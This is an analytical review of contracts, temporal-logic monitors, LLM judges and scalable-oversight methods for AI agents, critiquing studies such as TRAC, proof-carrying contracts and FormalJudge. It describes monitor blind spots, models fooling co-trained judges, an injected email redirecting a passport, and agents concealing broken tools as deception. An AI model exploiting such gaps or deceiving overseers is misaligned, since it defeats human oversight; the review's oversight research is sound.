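The word "contract" comes from a method for writing reliable software that Meyer (1992) set out in *Applying "Design by Contract"*. Eiffel Software's *Building bug-free O-O software* explains it with an airline ticket. The passenger must pay, bring only acceptable baggage and be at the airport at least five minutes before departure. The airline must then take the passenger to Chicago, but it need not carry a passenger who turns up late. Programmers call the passenger's obligations the precondition and the airline's obligation the postcondition. In a contract for an agent, the precondition corresponds to the assumption about the agent's surroundings, and the postcondition to the guarantee about its behaviour.

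Engineers later extended the idea to whole systems of hardware and software. *Contracts for system design* (Benveniste, Nickovic and colleagues, 2018) gives a unified account of the theory. In it, one component can replace another if it guarantees at least as much and assumes no more. A shop could replace its refund agent with one that never pays more than $30, because that agent still stays within the $42 limit. It could not use an agent that stays within the limit only when customers write in English, unless the original contract made the same assumption.

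### Where the proofs stop

All these results assume that someone has already supplied a formula and a record. Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, works out what the record must contain when the system is an AI agent. If two histories produce the same record but require different verdicts, no monitor reading that record can be right about both. For example, if events carry no task number, a monitor can't distinguish an approval for one task from an approval for another. Leaving out events that seem irrelevant can also change a verdict. If a rule accepts only approvals from the last six events, dropping routine events can make an old approval look recent.

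Ferrando also proves that a monitor prevents every unsafe effect if every action with an effect passes through it, actions pass one at a time, it rejects every unsafe action, and a rejection stops the action in practice. The proof assumes that the monitor is correct, which is in doubt for a model-written monitor.

Many existing records don't contain enough information for these methods to work well. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and Basagiannis (2026) replayed trajectories from three benchmarks, AgentDojo, R-Judge and STAC, through MonPoly, an existing temporal-logic monitor. The records seldom included approvals and never included timestamps, so a rule about what must happen before a risky action ended up flagging every risky action. Kekatos and colleagues attribute this imprecision to the data rather than the logic, and propose a twelve-field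 format for future records.

No theorem guarantees that the formula is written correctly either. An earlier paper, *Watchdogs and Oracles* (Ferrando, 2025), argued that engineers cannot trust specifications from a language model without checking them, and that they should still use formal methods to build the monitor and enforce its verdicts. If the work is divided this way, a new study needs to show that the formula matches the policy's meaning and that the monitor reads the relevant facts correctly from the record. An experiment showing that an automaton flags violations of its own formula mostly tests whether it was programmed correctly.

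### Temporal logic compared with LLM judges

An LLM judge can read a policy in plain English, so writing the policy as a formula is worth the extra work only if it improves monitoring. Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026) tested whether it does in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*. In their system, TRAC, a language model labels each step of a log with simple facts, such as whether the agent has just picked up a knife. A program then checks the labels against the rules by formula progression. They compared TRAC with LLM judges that read the whole log and the rules in English.

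The logs came from agents in three simulated settings. The agents delivered 20 packages by truck under 27 rules, cooked a meal under four rules, and measured temperatures in a science environment under five rules. One cooking rule allowed the agent to take the knife only if the agent would cut something within the next four steps.

TRAC achieved the highest F1 scores across the settings. Even with a small model doing the labelling, it matched or beat the largest models used alone as judges, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. Alamdari and colleagues also gave the judges worked examples and perfect labels for every step, but this did not reliably help. The judges evidently had trouble reasoning about the order of events as well as recognising them.

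The labelling models were right 98–99% of the time in the science and kitchen settings, except for the smallest model, Qwen 2.5 7B, which scored 87% in the kitchen. In the truck setting, every model scored between 77% and 79%. The strongest models did no better there than the weakest, so the lower scores may be due to how the researchers defined or presented the facts.

The design limits this comparison in two ways. First, the correct answers came from TRAC itself, running on perfect labels, so TRAC could lose marks only through labelling errors, while a judge could also lose them by reading an English rule differently from the formula. Second, no language model wrote the formulas. The researchers wrote them by hand for the kitchen and science settings, and software translated them from existing formal rules for the trucks. As in ContrAgent's main test, the results are therefore evidence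 about operating a monitor, not about writing one.

In a second experiment, Alamdari and colleagues measured how well judges perform as rules become more complex and logs get longer. They generated logs of random events, such as a red oval with the number 19 next to a deer, and asked models whether each log satisfied a rule. Half the logs did, so guessing would score 50%. The simple rule required one event to occur and another to follow between 1 and 1,000 steps later. The complex rule was a tree of alternatives with 16 permitted sequences of events.

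| What the researchers increased | Simple rule | Complex rule |
|---|---|---|
| Steps between the relevant events (1 to 1,000) | Smaller models began to slip at about 10 steps and fell to near chance. The strongest models stayed accurate. | The strongest models declined too, and smaller ones fell to chance. |
| Rules to check at once (1 to 20) | Smaller models declined markedly. | The strongest models declined too. |
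| Things described in each step | Smaller models declined. The strongest stayed accurate. | The strongest models declined too. |

Neither more precise wording nor adding the formula to the prompt reliably helped. The logs grew longer as the gap between events grew, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the gap from the effect of length. The models also date from 2024 and 2025 and had no tools. Newer models can probably handle longer logs, and a judge that can run code could write its own checking program, which would be a model-written monitor.

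A program has an advantage only on the faults its rules cover. In *trajectory-judge* (2026), a set of eight rules caught every fault of four types and none of two others. The researchers wrote another rule after seeing the faults, and it caught all 50 cases in which an agent had used the wrong tool, with no false alarms on the clean runs. But it also flagged 27 of 47 agent runs that the study's own checker had passed.

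Using an LLM judge to confirm a formal check is also risky. *AgentLTL* (2026) compared the two on whether the record of agents' tool use supported their answers. They agreed on 77.6% of 1,917 runs, but they would have agreed on about 75% by chance, given that the formal check accepted 20.9% of the answers and the judge only 6.4%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.09.

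The reported figures don't fit *AgentLTL*'s interpretation of the gap, which is that the judge required everything the formal check did and more. If every answer the judge accepted had also passed the formal check, the two would have agreed on about 85% of runs. At the reported rates, more than half of the answers the judge accepted must have failed the check. Either at least one of the methods was often wrong, or they were measuring different things.

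### Scalable oversight and work without an answer key

Research on scalable oversight began with the problem of limited human attention. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) recounts that Amodei and colleagues asked in 2016 how to use limited human oversight effectively when training AI models. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues shifted the emphasis to ability, asking how to supervise systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires.

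A contract works only if someone can state in advance what counts as a breach. The main methods of scalable oversight are for tasks whose correct answer can't be specified in advance. For example, if a shop asks an agent to explain why returns doubled in the spring, a contract can require the agent to consult the sales records, but it can't contain the right explanation.

Task decomposition deals with questions too large for anyone to judge as a whole. In 2018, Christiano and colleagues proposed iterated amplification, which *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes as building a training signal for a hard question from the answers to easier ones. For example, a supervisor who cannot assess an explanation for product returns might still be able to judge whether one product accounts for most of them.

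Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way to help a judge who could not have produced the right answer. Two models argue for opposing answers, and each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites the proof that, with optimal play, a judge limited to fairly quick computations could settle any question in PSPACE. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

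The experiments support a more modest claim. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, studies from 2023 and 2024 found that judges were more accurate when they heard a debate than when they questioned a single model that argued for the wrong answer half the time. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) points out that even the theory usually assumes a judge can certify the correct answer with enough help, and argues that research should make learning central.

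Critique helps find faults that nobody listed beforehand, whereas a contract can detect only the kinds of fault that its author included. In Saunders et al. (2022), a language model criticizes an answer so that a person can check specific objections instead of searching for errors unaided.

Weak-to-strong supervision asks whether a strong model can learn from a weaker supervisor's imperfect labels and end up better than the supervisor. Burns and colleagues (2024) tested this by training strong models on labels from weaker ones. (Developers of monitors also use "weak-to-strong" for a weaker model that checks a stronger agent, which is a different claim.)

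A neighbouring field called AI control designs monitoring that should hold up even if an agent is working against its overseers.

None of these methods is ready to replace contracts. Engels and colleagues (2025) measured oversight in four games, including debate and a search for hidden flaws in code. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), debate did best in that study for a given gap in ability, but oversight succeeded less often under every method as the overseen model grew stronger. *Comprehension Audits* found no documented case of a frontier AI company using such methods in production. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) considers it too early to rank the methods for agents in real use, partly because open-ended work often lacks steps with checkable answers.

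### Judges that train alongside the model

If oversight weakens as the overseen model improves, one response is to improve the judge too. Several groups tried this in 2026, mostly with judges that score a model's answers during training. *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) trained a model together with the verifier that checked its solutions. When the researchers froze the verifier, its error rate climbed as the model improved, and the model did worse on all five benchmarks than with joint training. *J-Zero* (2026) trained three models together, one to set problems, one to solve them and one to judge the solutions. It also found that improvement depended on training the judge, though only with models of up to 8 billion parameters.

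*VeriFine* (2026) alternated between improving a judge and improving a model that reasons about physical situations. Over three rounds, the model's reasoning score rose from 60.56 to 71.61, as measured by a separate evaluator that stayed the same throughout. Using a fixed evaluator makes the gain more credible, because a rising score from the judge in training could mean that the model had learned to give answers that judge scores highly without reasoning any better.

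A judge's accuracy is harder to report when the judge is trained alongside the model it evaluates. In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026), a model learned to write abstracts for grant applications while a judge learned to recognise its output. The judge's accuracy on the newest abstracts repeatedly fell and recovered as the model found new ways to fool it, while its accuracy on older abstracts stayed high. A test on stored examples would therefore have made the judge look dependable even when its accuracy on new abstracts was lowest. A study of a co-trained monitor should report results on the agent's current output and say when it measured them.

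These four systems use judges to improve a model, not to audit an agent's actions, so they are only indirect evidence about monitors. They are still relevant to contracts, which are fixed by design. An agent rewarded for satisfying a contract may learn to satisfy its wording in ways the author did not intend, much as models in these experiments outgrew a frozen judge.

### Whether contracts are a form of scalable oversight

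The case for counting contracts as scalable oversight is that checking a task can take much less work than doing it. To handle a refund, an agent has to understand the customer, find the order and interpret the policy, while the monitor only looks for an approval and compares a number with 42. Debate relies on the same difference. According to *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), theoretical work has shown that debate can let a limited verifier check complex claims with much less effort than solving them would take. TRAC also supports this view, since a small, cheap labelling model with the right formula did at least as well as an expensive judge.

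Using contracts shifts the difficulty to writing them, because someone has to foresee what could go wrong and express it precisely. Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that it may be hard to find a formula for a vaguely described behaviour, and that the choice of what to encode reflects whose interests come first. If a language model writes the contract, someone still has to judge whether the contract is adequate.

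The strength of this reply depends on the requirement. People can often set limits, permissions and the order of steps for work they could not do themselves. A hospital administrator can require a doctor's signature before any change of dose without knowing the right dose. But a doctor would have to write a clause specifying the right dose, and for some future work there may be no one with the expertise to write such a clause.

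Contracts therefore address the problem that Amodei and colleagues posed in 2016 better than the one Bowman and colleagues posed in 2022. A person can review a contract once and a program can then apply it to thousands of runs, so limited human attention covers much more work. But the reviewer still has to understand the work well enough to know what the contract should require.

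## Whether the contract states what people meant

A monitor can apply its contract without error and still miss misconduct that people care about if the contract is wrong or incomplete. Suppose the shop's managers want every refund to go back to the card that paid for the order, but the contract requires only approval and an amount within the $42 limit. An agent that sends an approved $40 refund to a stranger's card will pass. A test of how accurately the monitor enforces its contract would not reveal this gap.

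### Four faults

A contract can lose a qualifier, so that "Patients may view their own records" becomes code that lets any patient view any record. Code with this fault still compiles and runs normally. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026), in *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, asked Claude to translate access rules into code with a single prompt. Five of the translated rules contained a phrase such as "their own", and for three of those the code omitted the ownership condition. They also warn that "the assigned nurse" can turn into a permission for every nurse.

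A contract can also name the right events but get their order or timing wrong. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, had a language model translate an airline's policy, which requires a customer to confirm a cancellation before the agent carries it out. One faulty condition in the translations required the confirmation to be the customer's most recent message, so a customer who said yes and then asked how long the refund would take could no longer cancel.

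A contract omits some rules because its formal language cannot express them. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) examines the policies of three agent benchmarks and finds that ordinary program code could enforce 93 of 126 requirements, or 74%. Most of the rest concerned tone, made-up information, the order of steps in a conversation, or common sense. For example, a medical assistant must stay neutral and offer no medical judgement, which no check on its tool calls can establish. An engineer can replace such a rule with one that code can enforce, but the replacement may mean something else. The paper gives the example of an airline agent that may offer compensation only if the customer explicitly asks for it. A program could block compensation until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation", but it would then refuse a customer who writes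 "I want money for the delay".

Finally, the source text may leave out a rule because everyone assumed it. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a travel contract that requires a flight and a hotel but doesn't require their dates and destinations to match. An agent could satisfy every clause and still book a useless trip. Comparing a contract with its source text can reveal a lost qualifier, a wrong order or an omission, but not a rule missing from both.

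Tests for AI agents often leave the rules unstated. Of the 80 security and safety benchmarks that Hong and colleagues reviewed, 61% gave the agent no rules, and another 24% gave only goals with undefined terms, such as refusing anything "unsafe". They planned to write the missing rules for 20 of these benchmarks but gave up because the expected answers often conflicted. In one benchmark, the agent was supposed to refuse, on privacy grounds, to say whether a sales lead was qualified in one task, but to answer an almost identical question in another. No rule fits both cases, so a model writing one would have to guess.

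### What a proof guarantees

A formal proof about a monitored agent shows that the agent's behaviour satisfies a formula in every case that the mathematical model of the system allows. Neither the proof nor a solver check such as ActGov's uses the ordinary-language policy, so the result is just as valid if the formula has "any patient" where the policy has "the same patient".

Proof-carrying contracts take enforcement about as far as it can go. Ciliberto and colleagues designed a system in which the agent works inside a sandbox called the Airlock and can affect the outside world only through the contract's tools. With every tool call, the agent must supply a proof that the call will keep all the clauses true, whatever the outside services return. A small program checks the proof and runs the call only if the proof is correct. Checking is easy even when the proof was hard for the agent to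 find.

In the worked example, a family hires a travel agency's agent under three clauses. The agent may commit at most €2,000, send the passport only to the consulate, and book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. The agent first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no rating yet, so no valid proof exists and the booking doesn't go through. The agent then requests a rating, gets a 5, tries again and gets the same 5. Later, an email tells the agent to send the passport to another address. The Airlock rejects that call too, because the passport clause rules it out, so the Airlock doesn't need to recognise the email as an attack.

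Ciliberto and colleagues proved that the clauses hold at every moment while such a contract is running, even if the agent is malicious. They also provide versions of their proofs that the proof assistant Lean can check. The theorem's assumptions include a sound proof checker, tool descriptions that cover everything the tools can do, and an Airlock that the agent cannot bypass.

Protecting the family requires two further assumptions. First, the Airlock's records must describe the world correctly, so that when they show €900 spent, the real charge is no larger. Second, whenever the records comply with the clauses, the world must be safe according to a formal definition of "safe". Engineers can sometimes prove the second assumption. For example, if real spending never exceeds recorded spending, and recorded spending never exceeds €2,000, then real spending never exceeds €2,000 and the budget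 is safe.

But somebody also has to write the definition of "safe", and no proof can show that it captures what the family wants. Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge this and, in their sample risk assessment, list an incomplete definition as a risk that the parties accept. Some clauses depend on a language model's output. The hotel ratings, for example, come from a model and prompt that both sides fix when they sign, and the proofs treat those ratings as true by definition. A hotel could write its description to win a high rating, and every proof that relied on the rating would still be correct.

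Proofs can also give false assurance when language models write both the program and its specification, as in VeriGuard. Maji (2026), in *When Verification Is Not Agreement*, studied this with the entry criteria for clinical trials, which include numerical limits. One model wrote a formal specification, another wrote a program, and a verifier tried to prove that the program met the specification. When both models received the same list of facts extracted from the text, the proof succeeded on the first attempt for 50 of 52 documents. Maji concludes only that the models had no opportunity to disagree.

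Maji then had each model read the original text separately. Even with the same model in both roles, the proof succeeded for only 59.3% of the documents that could be compared. The strongest pair of models agreed on 34.4% and extracted contradictory limits from 42.7%. These figures probably exaggerate how unreliable the models are, because the prompt for one role called for a literal reading and the prompt for the other called for the clinical intent. They still show that a single translation, even a verified one, is weak evidence of what a text means. In another pairing, one program passed because it called the specification it was supposed to match.

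### How studies measure a translation

A contract's coverage and fidelity both need measuring. Coverage is the share of the policy's requirements that appear in the contract. Fidelity is whether each clause means the same as the requirement it stands for. A contract can do well on one and badly on the other. ContrAgent's replay over recorded runs showed that coverage also limits what a monitor can detect.

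In *Policy-as-Prompt*, Kholkar and Ahuja (2025) measured coverage directly by comparing the rules that language models extracted from design documents with reference policies written by security engineers. The documents described two applications in use at a company, one for human resources and one for a security operations centre. The best model, OpenAI's o1, found 53.3% of the reference rules for human resources and 19.4% for the security centre. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no false finds on the security documents but found only 2.8% of the rules, so checking only the rules it extracted would not have revealed how many it missed.

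They measured enforcement separately by putting extracted rules into prompts for LLM judges and testing each application on 100 inputs and 100 outputs with known answers. The best judge, GPT-4o, was right 68–73% of the time. That figure alone doesn't show how many rules the models missed.

The study covers only two applications, and newer models would probably find more of the rules. Its recall figures count every rule equally, so missing a rule about off-topic questions lowers recall as much as missing one about leaked salaries. The engineers deployed both policies after what the paper calls minimal changes, but the paper gives no recall figure for the corrected versions. It is therefore unclear whether the engineers restored the missing rules or didn't notice them.

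Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy used a different standard. They counted a translation of a statement about access rights as correct if the code compiled, passed a style checker, and correctly allowed one set of requests and refused another. Their pipeline splits a statement into parts, such as who may do what to which resource and under what condition, before writing the code. With Claude as the model, the pipeline produced correct code for 50.3% of the 372 statements, and the single prompt did so for 15.3%.

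Much of that gap comes from statements for which the single prompt returned no code. It produced code for 77 statements, while the pipeline accepted 206. On the 77 that both translated, the pipeline was correct for 90.9% and the single prompt for 74.0%.

To catch lost qualifiers, the pipeline searches each statement for phrases such as "their own" and sends the code back to the model if it has no condition on who owns the record. With this check, all five statements about ownership received the condition, compared with two of five for the single prompt. A similar check for words such as "pending" raised the score from five of nine to nine of nine. The samples are tiny, and the scores measure almost the same thing that the checks enforce, so perfect results were close to guaranteed. The scores also don't show what happens to qualifiers that the checks don't search for, such as "during business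 hours", which the paper leaves to future work.

A deeper problem is that the tests come from the same extracted parts as the code. If the model loses "for their team" while splitting up the statement, the phrase will be missing from both the code and the tests, and the translation will pass. The pipeline even adjusts the requests that should succeed to meet every condition in the generated code. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy say their measure falls short of full equivalence with the policy's meaning, and they plan to generate the tests independently.

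The third study concerns MedAgentBench, a benchmark for agents that work with electronic medical records. The benchmark has no safety policy, so Hong and colleagues used language models to draft one with 88 requirements, then wrote code by hand to enforce some of them. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, had Gemini 3 Pro translate the same policy into Cedar, an access-control language from Amazon. They replayed recorded runs and counted how many the Cedar rules would have blocked. In 300 runs on ordinary tasks, the handwritten code had already prevented every violation of its own rules. The Cedar rules would still have blocked 167 of those runs (55.7%). Mondl and colleagues conclude that their rules cover substantially more of the policy than the handwritten code does.

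A block rate can't show that the rules state what people meant, because a single rule that forbids everything would block every run. When an agent tried to add something to a medical record, the Cedar rules blocked 94–100% of runs, depending on the setting, in both ordinary and adversarial tasks. Many of those blocks may be right, since the two rules that fired most often require the user's confirmation before any such change, as the policy does. But the study has no set of legitimate changes that the rules should allow, and it doesn't report how many requirements the rules cover.

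The appendix prints every Cedar rule with a label for its source, which allows a rough count. The labels refer to 17 of the 56 items in the policy document. An item can contain several requirements, so this number isn't directly comparable with the number of requirements that the handwritten code enforces (23 according to Mondl and colleagues, 34 according to Hong and colleagues). Still, it gives little support to the claim of wider coverage. Four of the policy's eight sections have no Cedar rules because they deal with matters such as how the agent presents itself and explains clinical reasoning.

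Some of the printed rules also don't match the policy. The policy forbids the agent to retry a failed change unless it can confirm that the first attempt had no effect, but the Cedar version forbids retrying a failed change at all. Another Cedar rule requires orders for medical services to have the priority "stat", meaning immediately, so the agent can never submit a "routine" order. The policy forbids "stat" unless the user has asked for it. Mondl and colleagues took this rule from Hong and colleagues' software to make the comparison fair, and they acknowledge that it doesn't follow from the policy. Readers can find these faults only because the paper prints its rules in full, and other studies should do the same.

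### Which remedies work

One remedy is to translate the contract back into ordinary language for human review, as ContrAgent does. *Feedback Makes Perfect* (2026) uses a formula's structure to produce a precise description, so people can check the formula without learning the notation. *SCP-NL2TL* (2026) combines back-translation with a check that repeated translations of the same instruction agree, and rejects formulas that score badly. Checking for agreement helps catch random errors, but not a phrase that the model misreads the same way every time.

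Palumbo and colleagues tested a stricter version of back-translation. Every requirement in the airline's policy needed at least one rule, and every rule had to cite a requirement. A model described each rule without seeing the original wording, so it couldn't read the intended meaning into an ambiguous rule. The rules also had to agree with an LLM judge on every decision in a set of recorded runs, unless a review found the judge was wrong.

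Five translations passed all these checks. Palumbo and colleagues used each one to control an agent on three new tasks, with five attempts per task. The agent succeeded in 67% to 100% of attempts, depending on the translation. It succeeded in every attempt under a human-written policy. Seven of the eight failures happened because the rules wrongly blocked a cancellation. The airline accepts several grounds for cancelling and considers the customer's reason only if the claim relies on travel insurance, but the faulty rules required an accepted reason for every cancellation.

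The recorded runs could not have exposed this fault. They contained only three attempted cancellations, and the judge considered all three forbidden, so a rule against all cancellations would have matched its verdicts. The judge was also the same model as the translator, so both could misread the text in the same way. The human-written policy was the most informative part of the experiment because it showed that the new tasks were achievable and that the translations were at fault. But there were only three of these tasks, and success on them reveals little about rules that permit too much.

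Human references can also have faults. *Intent Formalization* (2026) reports that automated tests found a gap in a specification that expert reviewers had rated "strong". It also points out that only the user can ultimately judge whether a specification is correct. A reference from people who did not see the model's contract is still valuable because it is less likely to repeat the model's mistakes.

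Seeded violations are a more direct test. A researcher creates behaviour that is known to be wrong and checks whether the contract rejects it. *SpecRL* (2026) has a model propose plausible wrong outputs for computer programs, then scores each specification by the share it rejects. *MutDafny* (2025) describes a tool that made 118,458 small changes to 794 programs. On average, the programs' specifications caught 82% of the changes. A person has to review the changes that got through, because a change may be harmless. The researchers examined 284 of them and found that 77 exposed real weaknesses and 157 had no effect on what the program did. They could not classify the other 50.

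For the refund contract, a tester could take the record of a proper refund and make several faulty versions of it. One version removes the approval, another moves it to after the payment, and a third attaches it to a different order. Others raise the amount to $42.01 or send the money to a stranger's card. The contract should flag every faulty version.

These violations have to come from the policy or from people who know the business, not from the contract itself. In Maji's first experiment, the verifier rejected every deliberately corrupted version of the specifications, but the corruptions only varied clauses that were already there, so the test could not reveal a missing clause. Even a good seeded violation proves little by itself, because catching it shows only that the specification rejects at least one wrong output, as *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*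 (2026) points out.

A contract must also let harmless cases pass. For refunds, these could include a payment of exactly $42, a session in which the customer only asks about delivery, and a customer who confirms a refund and then asks another question. Testing these cases exposes rules that are too strict, in addition to the loose rules that seeded violations expose. One permitted cancellation among the recorded runs might have revealed the airline fault.

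Unstated rules are the hardest to test for, because someone has to think of them first. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest that an AI system could search for outcomes that satisfy a draft contract but look wrong, such as a flight and a hotel in different cities, and show them to the parties before they sign. This seems promising because people may find it easier to recognise a bad trip than to notice a missing clause, but the researchers have not tested it.

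### The check a study should pass

A study should report the quality of the contract, measured against a reference that the authoring model did not write, before it reports how well the monitor detects violations. Kholkar and Ahuja came closest, because people wrote their reference policies and the paper reports recall separately from enforcement accuracy. For the refund monitor, staff who had not seen the model's contract would list the shop's requirements, including those they take for granted, and write seeded violations and harmless cases for each one.

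Suppose people list 20 requirements and the contract has clauses for 15 of them, so its coverage is 75%. If 12 of the 15 clauses flag all their seeded violations and pass all their harmless cases, its measured fidelity is 80%. The contract handles 12 of the 20 requirements correctly, or 60%. The monitor might still catch 95% of the runs that violate the contract, but a paper that reported only this figure would leave out the eight requirements that the contract omits or gets wrong. The study should also name those eight, because a missing rule about whose card receives the money matters more than a missing rule about greetings.

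## Whether the labels and test cases are right

Even after researchers have checked a study's contract, they need correct labels for its test trajectories. These labels can come from the outcome (for example, whether the money reached the right card), from people who read the record, from the way researchers set up the test, or from another language model. If a benchmark's tools or reference answers are faulty, it can also mark a monitor's correct verdict as wrong.

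*FORMALJUDGE* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that combines a language model with a formal solver. The paper reports that the system beats LLM judges by a wide margin and lets small models catch deception by much larger ones. How far those results support a claim of oversight depends mostly on whether the labels are right.

### How FormalJudge reaches a verdict

An LLM judge must track many requirements at once. It can overlook one, make an arithmetic error or be misled by an agent's explanation. FormalJudge has the model answer many small questions and uses software to combine the answers.

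A language model first breaks the request into atomic facts, each simple enough to settle with one narrow question. The system then extracts the value of each fact from the trajectory. Ordinary code reads values in structured fields, such as prices, and the model answers the remaining questions using only the relevant part of the record. Next, the model writes a specification of how the facts combine into a verdict, using Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Dafny's tools pass the specification to Z3, the solver that ActGov also uses, and Z3 checks whether the requirements hold.

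In the worked example, a customer wants a trip to Paris for at most $800. If the trip includes a flight, the hotel stay must start on the day of arrival. The agent books a $450 flight that lands on 16 March and a $300 hotel stay that starts on 15 March. FormalJudge extracts five facts: there is a flight, the total is $750, the limit is $800, the arrival date is 16 March and the check-in date is 15 March. It then tests two rules:

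- total ≤ limit, or 750 ≤ 800, which is true
- flight → check-in ≥ arrival, or 15 March ≥ 16 March, which is false

The verdict requires both rules to hold, so the trajectory fails. An LLM judge could easily miss the one-day mismatch.

However, the date rule is looser than the customer's request. It accepts any check-in on or after the arrival date, so a stay that starts on 18 March would pass and leave the customer without a room for two nights. The rule should have used "=" instead of "≥", but Z3 would apply either version correctly.

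### The reported gains

Zhou and colleagues used three benchmarks. Agent-SafetyBench has 2,000 cases in which an agent could cause harm with its tools, for instance by following a link in a phishing email. VitaBench has 400 tasks, such as ordering food and booking travel, each with many constraints. Deceivers has 200 tasks in which an agent may hit an obstacle and pretend to have succeeded. The trajectories came from seven agent models: GPT-4o, Gemini-3.0-Pro, Claude-4.5-Sonnet and four sizes of Qwen-2.5, from 7 to 72 billion parameters. Claude-4.5-Opus was the judge for every method in the main comparison.

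The text mentions six LLM-judge baselines, but the main results cover five: a plain judge, one told to reason step by step, one given worked examples, one given a structured trajectory, and one that writes and runs Python checks. The table averages the published accuracies over the seven agents.

| Benchmark | Plain LLM judge | LLM judge with Python checks | FormalJudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench | 59.9% | 66.4% | 76.2% |
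| VitaBench | 66.2% | 69.8% | 74.8% |
| Deceivers | 65.4% | 74.7% | 93.7% |

Zhou and colleagues report that FormalJudge beats LLM judges by an average of 16.6 points. Their table gives 17.7 points over the plain judge, a discrepancy too small to matter. The gain over the judge with Python checks is smaller, at 11.3 points. The gain over the plain judge also varies a great deal between benchmarks, at 28 points on Deceivers but only 9 on VitaBench.

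The most ambitious claim is about weak judges overseeing strong agents. On Deceivers, the researchers paired each of the four Qwen models as judge with each of the four as agent. The accuracy of the LLM judges fell from 78–85% on the smallest agent to 62–71% on the largest, while FormalJudge stayed between 91% and 96%. With FormalJudge, even the smallest judge (7B) exceeded 90% on the 72B agent.

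### Which labels the scores depend on

According to the main text, three frontier models (GPT-5.2, Gemini-3.0-Pro and Claude-4.5-Opus) each judged every trajectory three times, and the majority verdict became the ground-truth label. Accuracy therefore means agreement with a panel of language models, one of which was also the judge. If the panel was wrong about a trajectory, a method that got it right was scored as wrong.

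The appendices describe a different source of labels for each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Source of the labels, according to the appendices |
|---|---|
| VitaBench | Claude-4.5-Opus alone, applying a ten-part checklist to every tool call |
| Agent-SafetyBench | The benchmark's notes on each task, with a vote of three models in ambiguous cases |
| Deceivers | The design of the experiment: working tools for honest runs, broken tools for deceptive ones |

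On VitaBench, Claude-4.5-Opus was both labeller and judge. The plain judge also ran on this model but agreed with the labels only 66% of the time, so using the same model doesn't inflate every score. But the labeller used a checklist covering items such as budgets, dates and quantities, which the plain judge didn't have. FormalJudge may have scored higher partly because it breaks the question down much as the labeller did, and the experiment can't separate this effect from better judgement.

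Agent-SafetyBench's notes on each task record whether an agent should refuse it or can complete it safely. Someone still had to decide what the agent did in each run, and Zhou and colleagues don't explain how they made that decision. People can label such records in large numbers. *Agent-SafetyBench* (2024) reports that 4,000 were labelled by hand. GPT-4o, used directly as the scorer, was right on only 75.5% of 200 records, while a model fine-tuned on the human labels reached 91.5%.

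The Deceivers labels matter most, because both the largest gain and the claim about weak judges depend on them. Each task had one version with working tools and one with broken tools. Runs with working tools counted as honest. Runs with broken tools were "expected to be deceptive" if the agent gave a substantive answer without disclosing the problem. Claude-4.5-Opus then checked a sample of 100 labels and reportedly agreed with 98.2% of them, although one verdict per label would give a whole-number percentage.

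A broken tool does not by itself make an agent deceptive, because the agent may report the problem. In the benchmark introduced by *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5 judged that GPT-4.1 failed to report a broken file-reading tool in 27.5% of runs and Kimi-k2 in 97.5%. Labelling every broken-tool run as deceptive would make nearly three-quarters of the labels for GPT-4.1 wrong.

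The disclosure condition avoids this error if someone applied it to each run, but there is some reason to doubt that anyone did. The experiment with weak judges used exactly 200 deceptive and 200 honest trajectories for each agent size, which is what 200 tasks would produce if the labels depended only on the state of the tool. Labels based on behaviour would probably have given different totals for different agents, though the researchers could have selected runs to make the numbers equal.

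If they did apply the condition, the comparison was unfair to the plain judge. FormalJudge's main rule for this benchmark flags a run if a tool had an error, the answer was substantive and the agent disclosed no problem. That is almost word for word the definition behind the labels. The plain judge only had to classify the agent as "honest or deceptive", without that definition. A fairer baseline would have included it in plain English.

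One of the paper's case studies shows how easy the task becomes once someone has supplied the definition. A user asked for a policy memo based on a briefing about media ethics. The file reader returned an error, but the agent wrote a detailed memo anyway and didn't mention the error. The plain judge classified this as honest, while FormalJudge classified it as deceptive because it checked separately for the error and the missing disclosure. A larger agent may write a more convincing memo, but the log would still contain the error and the memo would still not mention it. The 7B judge's result therefore shows that a small model can answer narrow questions about a large agent's record. Because the whole benchmark used the same 15 questions and five formulas, the result is little evidence of whether a small model could work out for itself what a stronger agent's misconduct would look like.

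Zhou and colleagues also gave agents the failed specification and let them try again. After three rounds, Claude-4.5-Opus's score on Agent-SafetyBench had risen from 70.7% to 99.8%. A model called ShieldAgent gave the final pass or fail verdicts, so this score also measures agreement with a model.

### What the formal step adds

Zhou and colleagues argue that a Python script checks only specific executions and may contain bugs, while a Dafny specification comes with a mathematical guarantee. The limit to specific executions applies equally to their own system. In the memo case, the specification contains three fixed values (there was an error, the answer was substantive, nothing was disclosed) and one line that combines them, so the solver has no range of cases to cover. Python would return the same answer from the same values, and according to the benchmark's settings, Dafny compiled its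 code to Python "for execution speed".

A solver would add something if it proved a general property, such as that the verdict is never "safe" if the agent follows a suspicious link. ActGov's solver proves properties of this kind. The specifications printed in the FormalJudge case studies don't include any. Dafny also doesn't protect against a badly chosen rule, as the hotel dates show.

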